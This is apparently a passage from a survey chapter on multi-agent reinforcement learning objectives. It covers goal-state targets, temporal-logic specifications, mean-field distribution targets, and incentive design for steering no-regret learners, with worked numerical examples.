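The map $m$ matters because a designer rarely wants one exact state. In a simulated battle, a complete joint observation includes the position and health of every unit. If the target were one such observation, the agents would have to kill the enemy and also place every friendly soldier on a particular spot. If $m$ returns only the enemy's total health, any state in which that total is zero counts as success.

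The choice of $\gamma$ also affects whether an early but temporary result scores higher than a later, permanent one. Suppose one policy cleans a river by step 5 but lets the pollution return at step 15, while another cleans it by step 10 and keeps it clean forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first scores $0.9^5 - 0.9^{15} \approx 0.38$ and the second $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the temporary clean-up ranks higher. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ranking reverses, with scores of about 0.09 and 0.90.

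Speed can outweigh certainty in the same way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that always arrives at step 20 and stays scores 0.12, while one that arrives at step 5 and stays half the time, but never arrives the other half, scores 0.30. A designer who cares only about completion can maximise its probability instead. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) do this in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and prove that a discounted version has the same optimum in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

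### Learning from episodes that failed

A goal is easy to state but hard to learn from, because the reward stays at zero until the group first succeeds. Nimonkar and colleagues get around this by using every episode as an example of reaching something. Their algorithm, independent contrastive reinforcement learning, repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each one chooses actions from its own local observation and the commanded goal, and all of them use copies of the same policy network.
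2. The algorithm picks one agent at one moment, with its observation $o$ and action $a$, and then a random later moment of the same episode. It computes what the whole group had achieved by then, say a total enemy health of 40. The episode may have been a defeat, but it is a perfectly good example of how to reach 40. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling.
3. Two neural networks, $\phi$ and $\psi$, turn the observation–action pair and the goal into points in a common space. The algorithm scores how well they fit by their closeness, $f(o,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(o,a) - \psi(g) \rVert$. Training pulls each pair towards the goal that really followed it and away from goals taken from other samples.
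4. The policy network learns to choose actions with a high $f$.

The third step is the contrastive part. For a batch of goals $g_1, \dots, g_K$, of which $g$ is the one that followed, the main term of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(o,a,g)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o,a,g_j)}}.$$

The loss is small when the network can distinguish the real future from the alternatives. Comparing $f$ across actions for a fixed goal then shows which action makes that goal more likely. The comparison links one agent's action to a result that the whole group produced, so it also partly solves credit assignment, the problem of finding out which agent's actions helped.

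The hope is that networks that have learned which actions take the enemy from 60 to 40 and from 40 to 20 may also favour actions that lead towards 0, before the agents have ever seen it. Relabelling alone doesn't seem to be enough. On one battle map, the full method won 82% of battles after eight million steps, compared with 31% for a variant with a single network in place of the two encoders, 38% for a method that imitates relabelled episodes, and none for an older relabelling method.

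Nimonkar and colleagues also report that the units on that map first fled to the edge, then learned to stand and shoot, and later learned to retreat while firing and to concentrate on one target. They say varied strategies appeared within two million steps, before the first win. That timing may not be typical, since their comparison of methods shows an average win rate of 8% on the same map after one million steps.

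### Battles and robots

The main tests use SMAX, a fast simulation modelled on battles in the video game StarCraft. Each agent controls one unit, and the enemy follows a fixed script. The goal given to the agents is a total enemy health of zero. The two main baselines, IPPO and MAPPO, are multi-agent versions of PPO, a standard reward-based algorithm, and receive a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise.

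| Battle | Goal-reaching | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines each | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots each | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 marines each | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are peak average win rates over five training runs. In the first battle, the goal-reaching agents won nearly three times as often as MAPPO, and in the other four they were the only ones of the three to win at all. MAPPO's 0.36 has a standard deviation of 0.49, which is consistent with two runs learning to win and three never winning. In the second battle, two methods designed for rare rewards, MASER and LAGMA, won 1% and 0% of the time. The advantage was smaller when the simulator randomised unit types and starting positions, and with five units per side MAPPO ended with the better average.

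These results show that the method can learn from a signal that arrives only on victory, but not that a goal is better than an informative reward, because the baselines weren't given one. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, combined contrastive goal learning with PPO and compared it with IPPO trained on the hand-designed rewards that normally come with each environment. In the SMAX battles the two did about equally well. In Connector, where agents on a grid lay paths that must not overlap, the goal-trained agents did better, and the gap grew with the size of the task. With 3 agents both methods succeeded in about 91% of episodes, while with 23 agents the goal-trained agents succeeded in 10.7% and IPPO in 0.6%. In a navigation task with continuous movement, the hand-designed rewards worked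 better.

Osman and colleagues also tried seven plausible reward functions and seven goal encodings across two of these tasks. The gap in performance between the best and worst was much larger for the reward functions than for the goal encodings. A designer with little time for tuning may therefore do better with a goal, at least when actions are discrete.

The robot tests by Nimonkar and colleagues gave mixed results. Separate agents controlled different limbs of a robot, and the goal was a point on the ground. The score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent within half a metre of that point.

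| Robot | Goal-reaching, one agent per limb | Goal-reaching, one controller | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 902 | 903 | 0 |
| Ant | 271 | 235 | 7 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Splitting the ant among several agents helped slightly, by about one standard deviation. The humanoid's 3 steps in 1,000 beat both alternatives but were too few to count as reaching the goal.

### One task, two encodings

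Designers can often express the same task through different goal maps, and the choice affects training. Nimonkar and colleagues repeated the battle with stalkers and zealots without a hand-made goal map. They used a full joint observation as the commanded goal, setting every enemy's health to zero and copying all the other values from an arbitrary earlier episode. Reaching this goal exactly would require matching irrelevant details, such as where the friendly units stand. The agents still did better than when the goal specified only total enemy health. The researchers suggest that the full observation carries information about how the battle works that total enemy health leaves out.

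So the encoding that most exactly matches what the designer wants may not train agents best. A designer can train on one encoding and evaluate on the other, as Nimonkar and colleagues did by reporting win rates in both cases.

The map can also create false successes. Units in these battles have a limited field of view, so an agent that has run away sees no living enemies. Osman and colleagues prevent this from counting as victory by treating every enemy out of sight as having full health.

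### What the goal leaves out

The original rewards for the StarCraft battles included a penalty when friendly units lost health. The goal "total enemy health is zero" has no such penalty, so a victory in which all three marines survive earns the same reward as an equally fast one in which two die. The agents still have a reason to keep one another alive when this helps them win, but no reason to avoid a sacrifice that speeds up the victory. The win rate doesn't reflect unit losses either, so the published results don't show how many units survived.

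A goal state also doesn't depend on who does the work to reach it. In the orchard, P1, P2 and P3 rank equally under the goal "clean enough", although B does nearly all the cleaning under P1 and takes turns with A under P3.

Side effects disappear from the objective in the same way. In Osman and colleagues' navigation task, robots cross a cluttered map, and the hand-designed reward penalises collisions and near-collisions. They describe the goal as arriving without a collision, but encode only the distance to the destination, with a target of zero. Scraping a wall affects this score only if it delays the robot.

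Whether the state lasts depends on $\gamma$, as in the river example, and on when the episode ends. If the episode stops at the first success, a river that is clean for one minute scores the same as one that stays clean for a century. The score also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a disaster, since a river that is never quite clean enough earns zero, just like one that nobody has tried to clean.

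To fix this, a designer could add to the goal map, asking for zero enemy health and at least two surviving marines. Survival then becomes a pass-or-fail condition, so a third survivor adds nothing and a victory with one survivor counts as a failure. A weighted reward is a more natural way to specify how much delay one marine's life is worth.

### Goals that unfold over time

Conditions on the route are easier to state in temporal logic, a formal language for properties of whole sequences of events. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, use a version called linear temporal logic, with the operators F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). Designers can nest them. Suppose the river is clean on days 3 to 5 and dirty on every other day, forever:

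| Formula | Meaning | True of this river? |
|---|---|---|
| F clean | Clean at some time | Yes |
| G clean | Clean from the start and always | No |
| F G clean | From some day on, always clean | No |
| G F clean | Clean again and again, without end | No |

A bare goal state corresponds to the first line. The third is what the village downstream probably wants.

For teams, Guo and colleagues add requirements on order and on numbers. One of their tasks has two agents moving among coloured regions:

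- Agent 1 must reach magenta and stay out of blue until then.
- Agent 2 must reach blue and stay out of yellow until then.
- Agent 1 may not enter magenta before agent 2 has reached blue.
- Both agents must be in green at the same moment.

Under the full specification, agent 2 goes to blue first, agent 1 then goes to magenta, and they meet in green. If the designer had specified only the final state, "both in green", the agents could have gone straight there. A planner breaks the full specification into subtasks, each with a region to reach and regions to avoid, and policies trained on such subtasks carry them out. In tests with three agents, the teams satisfied specifications with individual, order and number requirements in 91% of runs and violated them in 7%. The success rate was 83% for longer specifications.

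An agent that sees only the present can't tell whether its partner has already been to blue. The usual solution is an automaton, a diagram of stages with an arrow for each event that moves the task forward. The agents receive the current stage along with their observations. If the arrows also carry rewards, researchers call the automaton a reward machine. In *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025), for example, the team receives a reward of 1 when its reward machine reaches an accepting stage and 0 before that. The machine also includes a condition under which the task has failed.

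In experiments by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, two agents collect numbered tokens in rooms whose doors open only while someone stands on a button. Each agent's task is represented as an automaton, which shrinks as the agent completes stages. For example, "reach token 6, then token 8" becomes "reach token 8" once the agent has reached token 6. Each agent sees both automata, and the trained agents held doors open for each other. In one layout, they completed all their tasks in about 82% of episodes when the mixed tasks had up to five stages, and in about 52% when they had up to ten.

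Splitting a goal into stages also lets a designer set a standard for the whole team and derive one for each stage. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, start from a required probability that the team will finish. In their example, a knight, a rook and a king move like chess pieces through a maze and must press coloured plates to open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. The yellow plate must be pressed twice. The first time, only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. The second time, the rook presses it while the knight holds down the blue plate. The yellow plate is in the same state both times, but at different stages of the task and with a different piece responsible.

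Each step then has a set of states that count as success and a required success rate. The rates have to be high because failures accumulate. If a plan has six steps and each succeeds with probability 0.97, the whole plan succeeds only 83% of the time. The algorithm trains the pieces on steps that miss their required rate, and can reassign a step or change the route. When the king reached the throne in only 55% of trials by one route, the algorithm switched to another. The method carries out only one step at a time, but it succeeded in every final evaluation on three other benchmarks, with five training runs on each.

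All these systems need someone to supply a rule for recognising the relevant events. Such a rule is easy to write for "token 6 reached" and much harder for "the patient is comfortable".

### Targets for a whole population

With thousands of identical agents, a designer may not care where any particular one is. The target can then be a distribution, such as 60% of delivery vans in the city and 40% in the suburbs. *Learning Sampled-data Control for Swarms via MeanFlow* (2026) describes steering a swarm from a starting distribution to a target distribution, and *Rapid Mean-Field Formation Transport with a Shared-Representation Neural Fokker-Planck Controller* (2026) treats formation control the same way.

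Mean-field methods replace individual interactions with the effect of the whole population on a typical agent. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Mean-Field Control* (2026) distinguishes mean-field control, in which the population shares one objective, from mean-field games, in which each agent pursues its own objective and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. A designer's target distribution falls under mean-field control.

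*Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control* (Meunier, Pham and Reisinger, 2026) includes an example small enough to check by hand. Each agent is in state 0 or state 1 and can stay or try to move. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 from state 0 and 0.8 from state 1. The reward includes a heavy penalty for the distance between the actual distribution of agents and a target with 60% of them in state 0. An optimal policy is to try to move with probability 0.8 from state 0 and 0.75 from state 1.

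An agent in state 0 then moves with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and one in state 1 with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Whatever the starting distribution, 40% of agents are in state 1 after one step:

$$0.4\,\mu(0) + 0.6 \cdot 0 + (1-0.6)\,\mu(1) = 0.4\,[\mu(0)+\mu(1)] = 0.4,$$

where $\mu(0)$ and $\mu(1)$ are the shares in the two states. The population has reached its target and stays there. The agents, however, do not. At every step 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of them move from state 0 to state 1, and another 24% move back. If these were vans, nearly half the fleet would cross the city at every step to keep the map looking the same. A policy that told everyone to stay once the target was reached would score just as well from then on.

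In a later experiment, Meunier and colleagues charge for movement. Agents on a ring of ten positions take an action $a$ of −1, 0 or +1, and the reward at each step is

$$-\lambda \lvert a \rvert - \sum_x \left(\mu(x) - \mu_{\text{target}}(x)\right)^2,$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$. The first term puts back a cost that the target distribution ignores. Neither term depends on who is where. If one position is unpleasant, the score is the same whether the agents take turns in it or one of them stays there forever.

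### When a state target fits

A state target suits physical tasks that have a recognisable end and are carried out by agents with no separate interests. It also has an advantage over welfare when agents do have interests but the designer can't compare them. For example, a designer can aim for a clean river without deciding how much A's points are worth relative to B's. A state target is also the right kind of objective when the designer values the state itself, as the village downstream values the river.

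A goal state is a poor target when more is always better. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that nearly any benchmark can become a goal-reaching task, and for several games they propose the goal "set payoff to $K$", where $K$ may be arbitrarily large, which amounts to maximising reward. If $K$ is out of reach, every policy scores zero under the formula for $J$, so any progress comes from how the learning method generalises, not from the objective.

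State targets are also a poor choice when the agents stand for people who bear different costs. Here a designer can use the state as a condition and welfare to choose among the policies that meet it:

$$\max_\pi \; W(R_1, \dots, R_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi(\text{goal reached}) \ge p.$$

In the orchard, all four plans meet the condition "clean enough", so the choice between them depends on the welfare function. Only P4 meets the condition "spotless", so the welfare function doesn't affect the choice.

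## When should the target be the agents' behaviour itself?

A goal-state objective doesn't depend on how the agents reach the state or who does the work. A designer who cares about either can score behaviour directly, by choosing a target joint action or joint policy and measuring how closely the agents follow it. Some objectives depend on the joint action but have no such target. For example, the emissions objective for the road network treats all route choices with the same emissions as equally good.

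### Measuring the distance from a target

When agents choose among separate actions, a designer can count how often they miss the target. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, use the share of rounds in which the joint action $a_t$ differs from the target $d$:

$$\delta(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq d\}.$$

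When actions are amounts, such as kilowatts of electricity, the distance from the target can be numerical. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds up the squared distances between each agent's action and its target.

Neither measure shows how much harm a departure from the target does. Suppose two households share a 14 kW power line and the target is 7 kW each. The squared distance from the target is 1 + 1 = 2 whether they use 6 and 8 kW or 8 and 8 kW, but only the second pair overloads the line.

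A pattern such as taking turns involves more than one joint action, so the target can be a set of frequencies for how often each joint action should occur. In the orchard, A would clean and B would pick in half the rounds, and they would swap roles in the other half. Strict alternation matches these frequencies, but so does assigning the roles by coin toss every morning. If the order matters, the target has to be a policy that depends on what happened in earlier rounds.

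Measures based on what the agents did also leave out what they would have done in other situations. If no pedestrian appears, a car that would have braked for one gets the same score as a car that would not have.

### Why prescribe behaviour?

Behaviour is often easier to observe than its results. Crashes between self-driving cars are rare, so comparing two fleets by crash rate takes a huge number of trips, whereas a designer can check within minutes whether the cars keep a safe distance. Some rules also concern the behaviour itself. A ban on price-fixing, for example, forbids sellers from agreeing on a price even if that price is reasonable.

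Another reason is predictability. If driving on the left and driving on the right are equally good for everyone, no welfare function ranks one above the other, but drivers still need to know which to expect. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, add that people may fail to find a complicated equilibrium, so a designer may prefer one with a simple strategy, such as choosing at random with equal probabilities. A designer may also want the agents to spread out so that every road gets some traffic or every customer gets served.

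The main objection is that the designer has to know the right behaviour in advance. Suppose A and B discover a way to run the orchard that gives each of them 5 points instead of the 4 they get from taking turns. The new plan has a higher sum, product and minimum, but a designer whose target is turn-taking counts it as a failure. The agents can't improve on the target, and if conditions change, they keep following a plan made for the old ones.

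The target often comes from another objective. Vasileiou and colleagues, for instance, start from a social cost that depends on the joint action, and use the joint action that minimises it as the target. This makes sense for a planner who can work out the best joint action but doesn't control how the agents learn. If the planner's model of the social cost is inaccurate, though, the target may not be the best joint action.

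A designer can also accept any joint action from a set, such as those where at least one agent cleans the river. This leaves the agents some freedom but makes the incentives harder to design.

### What does it cost to make agents choose the target?

Suppose an outside party wants agents to adopt a target joint action but can't change the rules, forbid actions or charge anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, ask how much it would actually have to pay. They assume only that no agent uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another one is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case.

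In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outside party wants them to choose different providers. It promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4 if agent 2 chooses fast, 6 against 2 if it chooses slow). Agent 2 does better with the slow provider whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3 if agent 1 chooses fast, 12 against 6 if it chooses slow). They therefore choose different providers, and the outside party pays nothing.

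The same idea gives the general cost. Let $z$ be the target joint action, $U_i$ agent $i$'s reward, and $z_{-i}$ the other agents' target actions.

1. If the others follow the target, agent $i$ gains $U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)$ by switching to action $x_i$. To make the target action at least as good, the outside party has to pay $i$ at least the largest such gain. It really does have to pay, because this is the situation that arises when everyone follows the target.
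2. If some other agent departs from the target, the party can promise $i$ whatever makes its target action at least as good as the alternatives, plus a little extra. These promises cost nothing, because with them in place no agent departs.

The smallest possible cost is therefore

$$k(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i}\left[U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\right].$$

At a pure Nash equilibrium, every agent picks one action with certainty and none can gain by switching, so the cost is zero. Any other target has a positive cost.

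In the prisoner's dilemma introduced at the start, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore requires giving each agent 2 extra points, or 4 in total. One way to achieve it is to promise each agent 2 points for cooperating with a cooperator and 1.1 for cooperating with a defector. The table compares the possible targets.

| Target | Total reward from the game | Cost of payments | Reward minus cost |
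|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A designer who subtracts payments from the total reward would choose the second row, because only the cooperator needs a payment. The cooperator would end up with 1 point and the defector with 5. If the designer instead counts payments as transfers, which one party loses and another gains, mutual cooperation is best.

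The method requires that the outside party can observe the agents' actions and that the agents trust it to pay. Targets that involve chance are harder to observe, because the party can't infer the probabilities from a single action. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest that the party could either be an administrator who can read the agents' programs or use a device that draws actions at random and recommends them to the agents.

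Such a device can also improve the result. In the example with two providers, there is an equilibrium in which each agent independently chooses the fast provider with probability 0.8, and each gets an average of 3.6. If a device tosses a coin to decide who gets the fast provider, each gets an average of 5, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. This arrangement is called a correlated equilibrium, and it too costs nothing to implement.

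Accepting a set of joint actions makes the problem much harder. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, prove that finding suitable promises is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero. The problem is hard because the designer has to choose, for each unwanted strategy, an acceptable one that will dominate it. They also report that the original proof of hardness for sets contained an error, which their proof avoids.

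If the target is a pattern of behaviour over time, the payments to agents must depend on what has happened so far. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (2024) uses reward machines for this and subtracts the payments from the global payoff.

### Steering agents that learn

Learning agents may use a dominated strategy for a while before they discover that it is a poor choice. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, therefore replace the assumption about dominated strategies with one about learning. Let $v_{i,t}(x)$ be what agent $i$ would get in round $t$ from strategy $x$, including payments, given what the others did. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

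$$\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{i,t}(x) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{i,t}(x_{i,t}),$$

the extra reward it would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round tends to zero. Several standard algorithms guarantee this, typically with a total regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$, although agents trained with large neural networks usually come without such a guarantee.

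In the steering problem, a mediator watches the agents play the same game repeatedly and pays them non-negative amounts. The mediator knows the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret. Its goal is to get the agents to play a target equilibrium in nearly every round, while the average payment per round shrinks to zero.

A fixed total budget isn't enough to guarantee that a mediator can steer no-regret learners to the behaviour it wants. Suppose two agents can settle on either of two equilibria, both choosing A or both choosing B, and the mediator wants B. After a start-up period, the agents choose A whenever the payments on offer leave A an equilibrium. In any other round, they choose actions that earn them more than half a point in payments. A budget of 100 points can cover at most 200 such rounds, and once it runs out, the agents stay at A forever. Their regret is still low enough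 for them to count as no-regret learners.

The average payment can nevertheless vanish. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target is a pure Nash equilibrium, the mediator can use this rule:

| What agent $i$ does | What the others do | Payment to $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the target | All follow it | $\alpha$ |
| Follows the target | At least one departs | $1 + \alpha$ |
| Departs | Anything | 0 |

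When the others follow the target, agent $i$ can't gain by departing, because the target is an equilibrium. When someone else departs, $i$ might gain up to 1 by departing too, but it would lose the payment of $1+\alpha$. So an agent always loses at least $\alpha$ by departing, and an agent with total regret $R$ can depart in at most $R/\alpha$ rounds.

Suppose two agents each have a regret of at most $\sqrt{T}$, which is 100 over 10,000 rounds. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each agent then departs from the target in at most 1,000 rounds, or 10% of the time. The average payment to each agent is at most 0.2 per round, made up of 0.1 for following the target and 0.1 for the rounds in which the other agent departs. Over 100 million rounds, the mediator can set $\alpha = 0.01$, which limits departures to 1% of rounds and the average payment to 0.02. Both limits shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so making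 them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The limit on the total payment to each agent grows from 2,000 points to 2 million.

Games with several steps are harder to steer if the mediator sees only what happened and not what the agents would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues show this with a version of the stag hunt, in which agents can hunt hares alone or join a hunt for a stag that succeeds only if everyone joins. To move agents away from hunting hares, the mediator has to reward those who join when others don't. In this version it rarely sees that happen, and less often the more agents there are, so the reward has to be large to make a difference. No fixed limit on payments per round is enough for every such game. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds $T$, steering works again, but the average payment shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$.

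Payments alone also fail for some equilibria in which agents choose at random. Suppose two agents get 1 point each if they choose the same action and lose 1 point each if they don't, while a third agent loses 10 points whenever the first two match. The equilibrium with the highest total has the first two choosing at random, because they then match only half the time. But the first two can keep matching without regret, and the mediator can't prevent this with payments whose average shrinks to zero.

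The mediator can solve this problem by giving advice. In each round it draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each agent its part. Following the recommendation is then a single deterministic strategy, so the mediator can reward it with the same kind of payments and steer the agents to any mixed or correlated equilibrium.

### Steering without knowing the rewards

A mediator may not know what the agents want. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a principal pays the agents and learns what they want from how they respond. The principal can't reliably do this by trying different payments until an agent switches actions, because a no-regret learner also reacts to past payments. An agent that has done much better than every fixed strategy so far can behave in almost any way for a long time and still have no regret.

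The principal instead treats the problem as a zero-sum game. The agent tries to maximise its reward plus the payment, and the principal adjusts the payments to minimise this total. Suppose one action is worth 0.7 to the agent and another 0.4. The two sides are in balance when the payment for the second action is 0.3 higher than for the first, so the principal can estimate the difference from the average payments. The number of rounds needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and grows as a polynomial in the number of joint actions. With several agents, the principal sends signals to study one agent at a time, and assumes each agent has no regret within the rounds for each signal.

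The principal can learn only how an agent's reward changes with the agent's own action. Suppose we subtract 4 from each agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the other agent cooperates. Defecting still beats cooperating by 2 points against a cooperator and by 1 point against a defector, so the agents behave as they did before. But mutual cooperation now gives each agent −1 instead of 3, which is worse than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. Even a principal that learned the incentives perfectly couldn't tell which of the two games the agents were playing, so it would need an objective from another source to decide whether cooperation was worth promoting.

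The principal can then use what it has learned to steer the agents. The researchers now allow payments that never vanish, as long as they are worth the cost. Their benchmark is the highest achievable value of the principal's utility minus its payments. They prove that no principal can exceed this benchmark in the long run, even with full knowledge of the game. They also prove that their algorithm approaches it at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ without prior knowledge of the agents' rewards. If the principal's utility is the total reward, the benchmark in the prisoner's dilemma is again the one-sided outcome.

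Uncertainty can also concern the state of the world. In a game studied by Yorulmaz and colleagues, two agents repeatedly decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. A mediator knows the conditions, sends public signals and wants both agents to invest in every round. Suppose that joint investment gives each agent 2 points in good conditions and −2 in bad ones, that conditions are good 30% of the time, and that not investing gives 0. Agents who always invest then average 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8 per round. Signals can't change that average, so the mediator would have to pay each agent at least 0.8 per round indefinitely. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that in some such games neither information alone nor information combined with vanishing payments is enough. Their solution pays enough to make investing worthwhile even in bad conditions, which here takes more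 than 2 points per round.

For large populations, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a mediator that knows neither the agents' rewards nor how the environment responds to their actions. The mediator has to pay agents to explore while steering them towards the target. The average gap between actual and desired behaviour still shrinks to zero, as does the average amount the mediator pays beyond what is needed to keep the target an equilibrium.

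The 2023 study of steering left open whether a mediator that saw only what happened in each round could find the best equilibrium while steering agents towards it. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) showed that it could, even without knowing the agents' rewards. The mediator starts with its own objective, learns the agents' incentives, computes the best correlated equilibrium and steers towards it, repeating these steps as it learns more. The designer supplies only a score for outcomes, which partly answers the objection that the designer has to know the right behaviour in advance. Over $T$ rounds, the gaps in behaviour and in the mediator's score shrink roughly like $T^{-1/4}$, and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$. Halving the bound on the average payment therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds. As in the work on learning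 a game through payments, each agent must have no regret within each context that the mediator sets up.

### Changing the rewards as little as possible

A designer who controls the rewards can rewrite them instead of adding payments. For two-player zero-sum Markov games, Wu and colleagues look for the smallest change to the rewards that makes a target joint policy the only equilibrium and keeps the game's value (player 1's average reward at equilibrium) within a chosen range. Because the target is then the only equilibrium, any method that finds an equilibrium will find it.

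They mention the finger game Morra as a game that is unfair to one player. In a common version, two players each show one or two fingers. If the numbers match, player 1 wins the total, 2 or 4. If they differ, player 2 wins 3. At equilibrium each player shows one finger with probability 7/12, and player 1 loses an average of 1/12 per round. Suppose a designer wants a fair game in which both players choose with equal probabilities. Player 1's rewards in every row and column then have to add up to zero, so the new game must have the form on the right:

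$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} a & -a \\ -a & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total change is $|a-2| + 2|a-3| + |a-4|$, which is smallest at $a = 3$. Raising the prize of 2 to 3 and cutting the prize of 4 to 3 is enough.

For a general one-step game, let $R$ be the table of player 1's rewards, $R^\circ$ the original table, $p$ and $q$ the target strategies, and $v$ the value. The designer solves

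$$\min_{R,\,v}\; \ell(R, R^\circ)$$

subject to these conditions:

- Against $q$, every action that player 1 uses under $p$ earns exactly $v$, and every other action earns at most $v - \iota$, where $\iota$ is a small positive margin.
- Against $p$, every action that player 2 uses under $q$ costs it exactly $v$, and every other action costs it at least $v + \iota$.
- The value and all rewards stay within their permitted ranges.

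All these conditions are linear, so if the cost $\ell$ is convex, the problem is convex too and standard methods solve it efficiently. The solution might still have other equilibria, so the algorithm adds a small random change that keeps the conditions satisfied and makes the equilibrium unique with probability 1.

A solution exists exactly when the two players' target strategies use the same number of actions and the permitted values include one strictly between the lowest and highest allowed rewards. To see why the numbers must match, suppose player 1 always chooses one action while player 2 mixes two. Player 2 must be indifferent between its two actions, so shifting their probabilities slightly would give another equilibrium. Wu and colleagues extend the method to games with several steps.

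When rewards can take only certain values, such as whole points, the problem is no longer convex. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) uses integer programming in such cases to make a target action profile the unique equilibrium.

The mathematics is the same whether the person changing the rewards wants to help the players or exploit them. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker could install a target policy and choose a value that favours one player. A target that involves chance would be harder to detect, because most games have equilibria of that kind, and players might become suspicious if the altered game had an obvious best action. Normal-looking behaviour therefore doesn't rule out manipulation, so an auditor has to check where the rewards came from.

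### Learning preferences while setting prices

Other planners can charge agents as well as pay them, for example through road tolls or electricity prices, and this changes what a target costs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 3 for defecting makes cooperation each agent's best choice whatever the other does. The planner spends nothing, and no agent pays the fine because none defects.

A price can lead an agent to choose a target action, as in the household example. Suppose a household would like to use 10 kW, and using $x$ kW instead causes it an inconvenience of $(x-10)^2$. The planner wants it to use 7 kW. With a price of $p$ per kilowatt, the household minimises $(x-10)^2 + px$, which gives $x = 10 - p/2$, so the right price is 6. The planner can instead charge $6(x-7)$, which has the same effect on behaviour, but a household at the target then pays nothing. The household still bears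 an inconvenience of 9 that it would not have without the scheme.

If the planner doesn't know the household's preferences, it has to learn them from how the household responds to different prices. In the earlier of their two 2026 papers, Vasileiou and colleagues alternate between random prices, which reveal preferences, and the price their current estimate suggests. A response is useful only if it lies inside the household's possible range. If a price is so high that the household uses no power, the planner learns only that a lower price might have had the same effect. As the estimates improve, the planner needs fewer random prices, and the average squared distance from the target tends to zero.

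That paper assumes that one agent's costs don't depend on what the others do. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) drops this assumption. The error in the estimated preferences shrinks like $t^{-0.5}$ after $t$ rounds, and the total squared excess in social cost grows no faster than $t^{0.5}\log t$, so the average per round goes to zero. These guarantees depend on strong assumptions about the agents. Their marginal costs must be polynomials of a known degree, a convexity condition must ensure that there is only one equilibrium, and the agents must reach that equilibrium after every change in prices. No-regret learners may take a long time to reach it, or may never reach it.

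*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to whole sequences of actions in an environment that changes over time, as with cross-border pollution. If the planner knows the agents' preferences, it can choose charges and payments that cancel out and make the social optimum the only equilibrium. If it has to learn the preferences, the average excess social cost and the average budget imbalance both tend to zero. The planner must know how the environment responds to actions, and the agents' costs must be quadratic. The agents must also commit to a full plan at the start of each season and play the equilibrium straight away.

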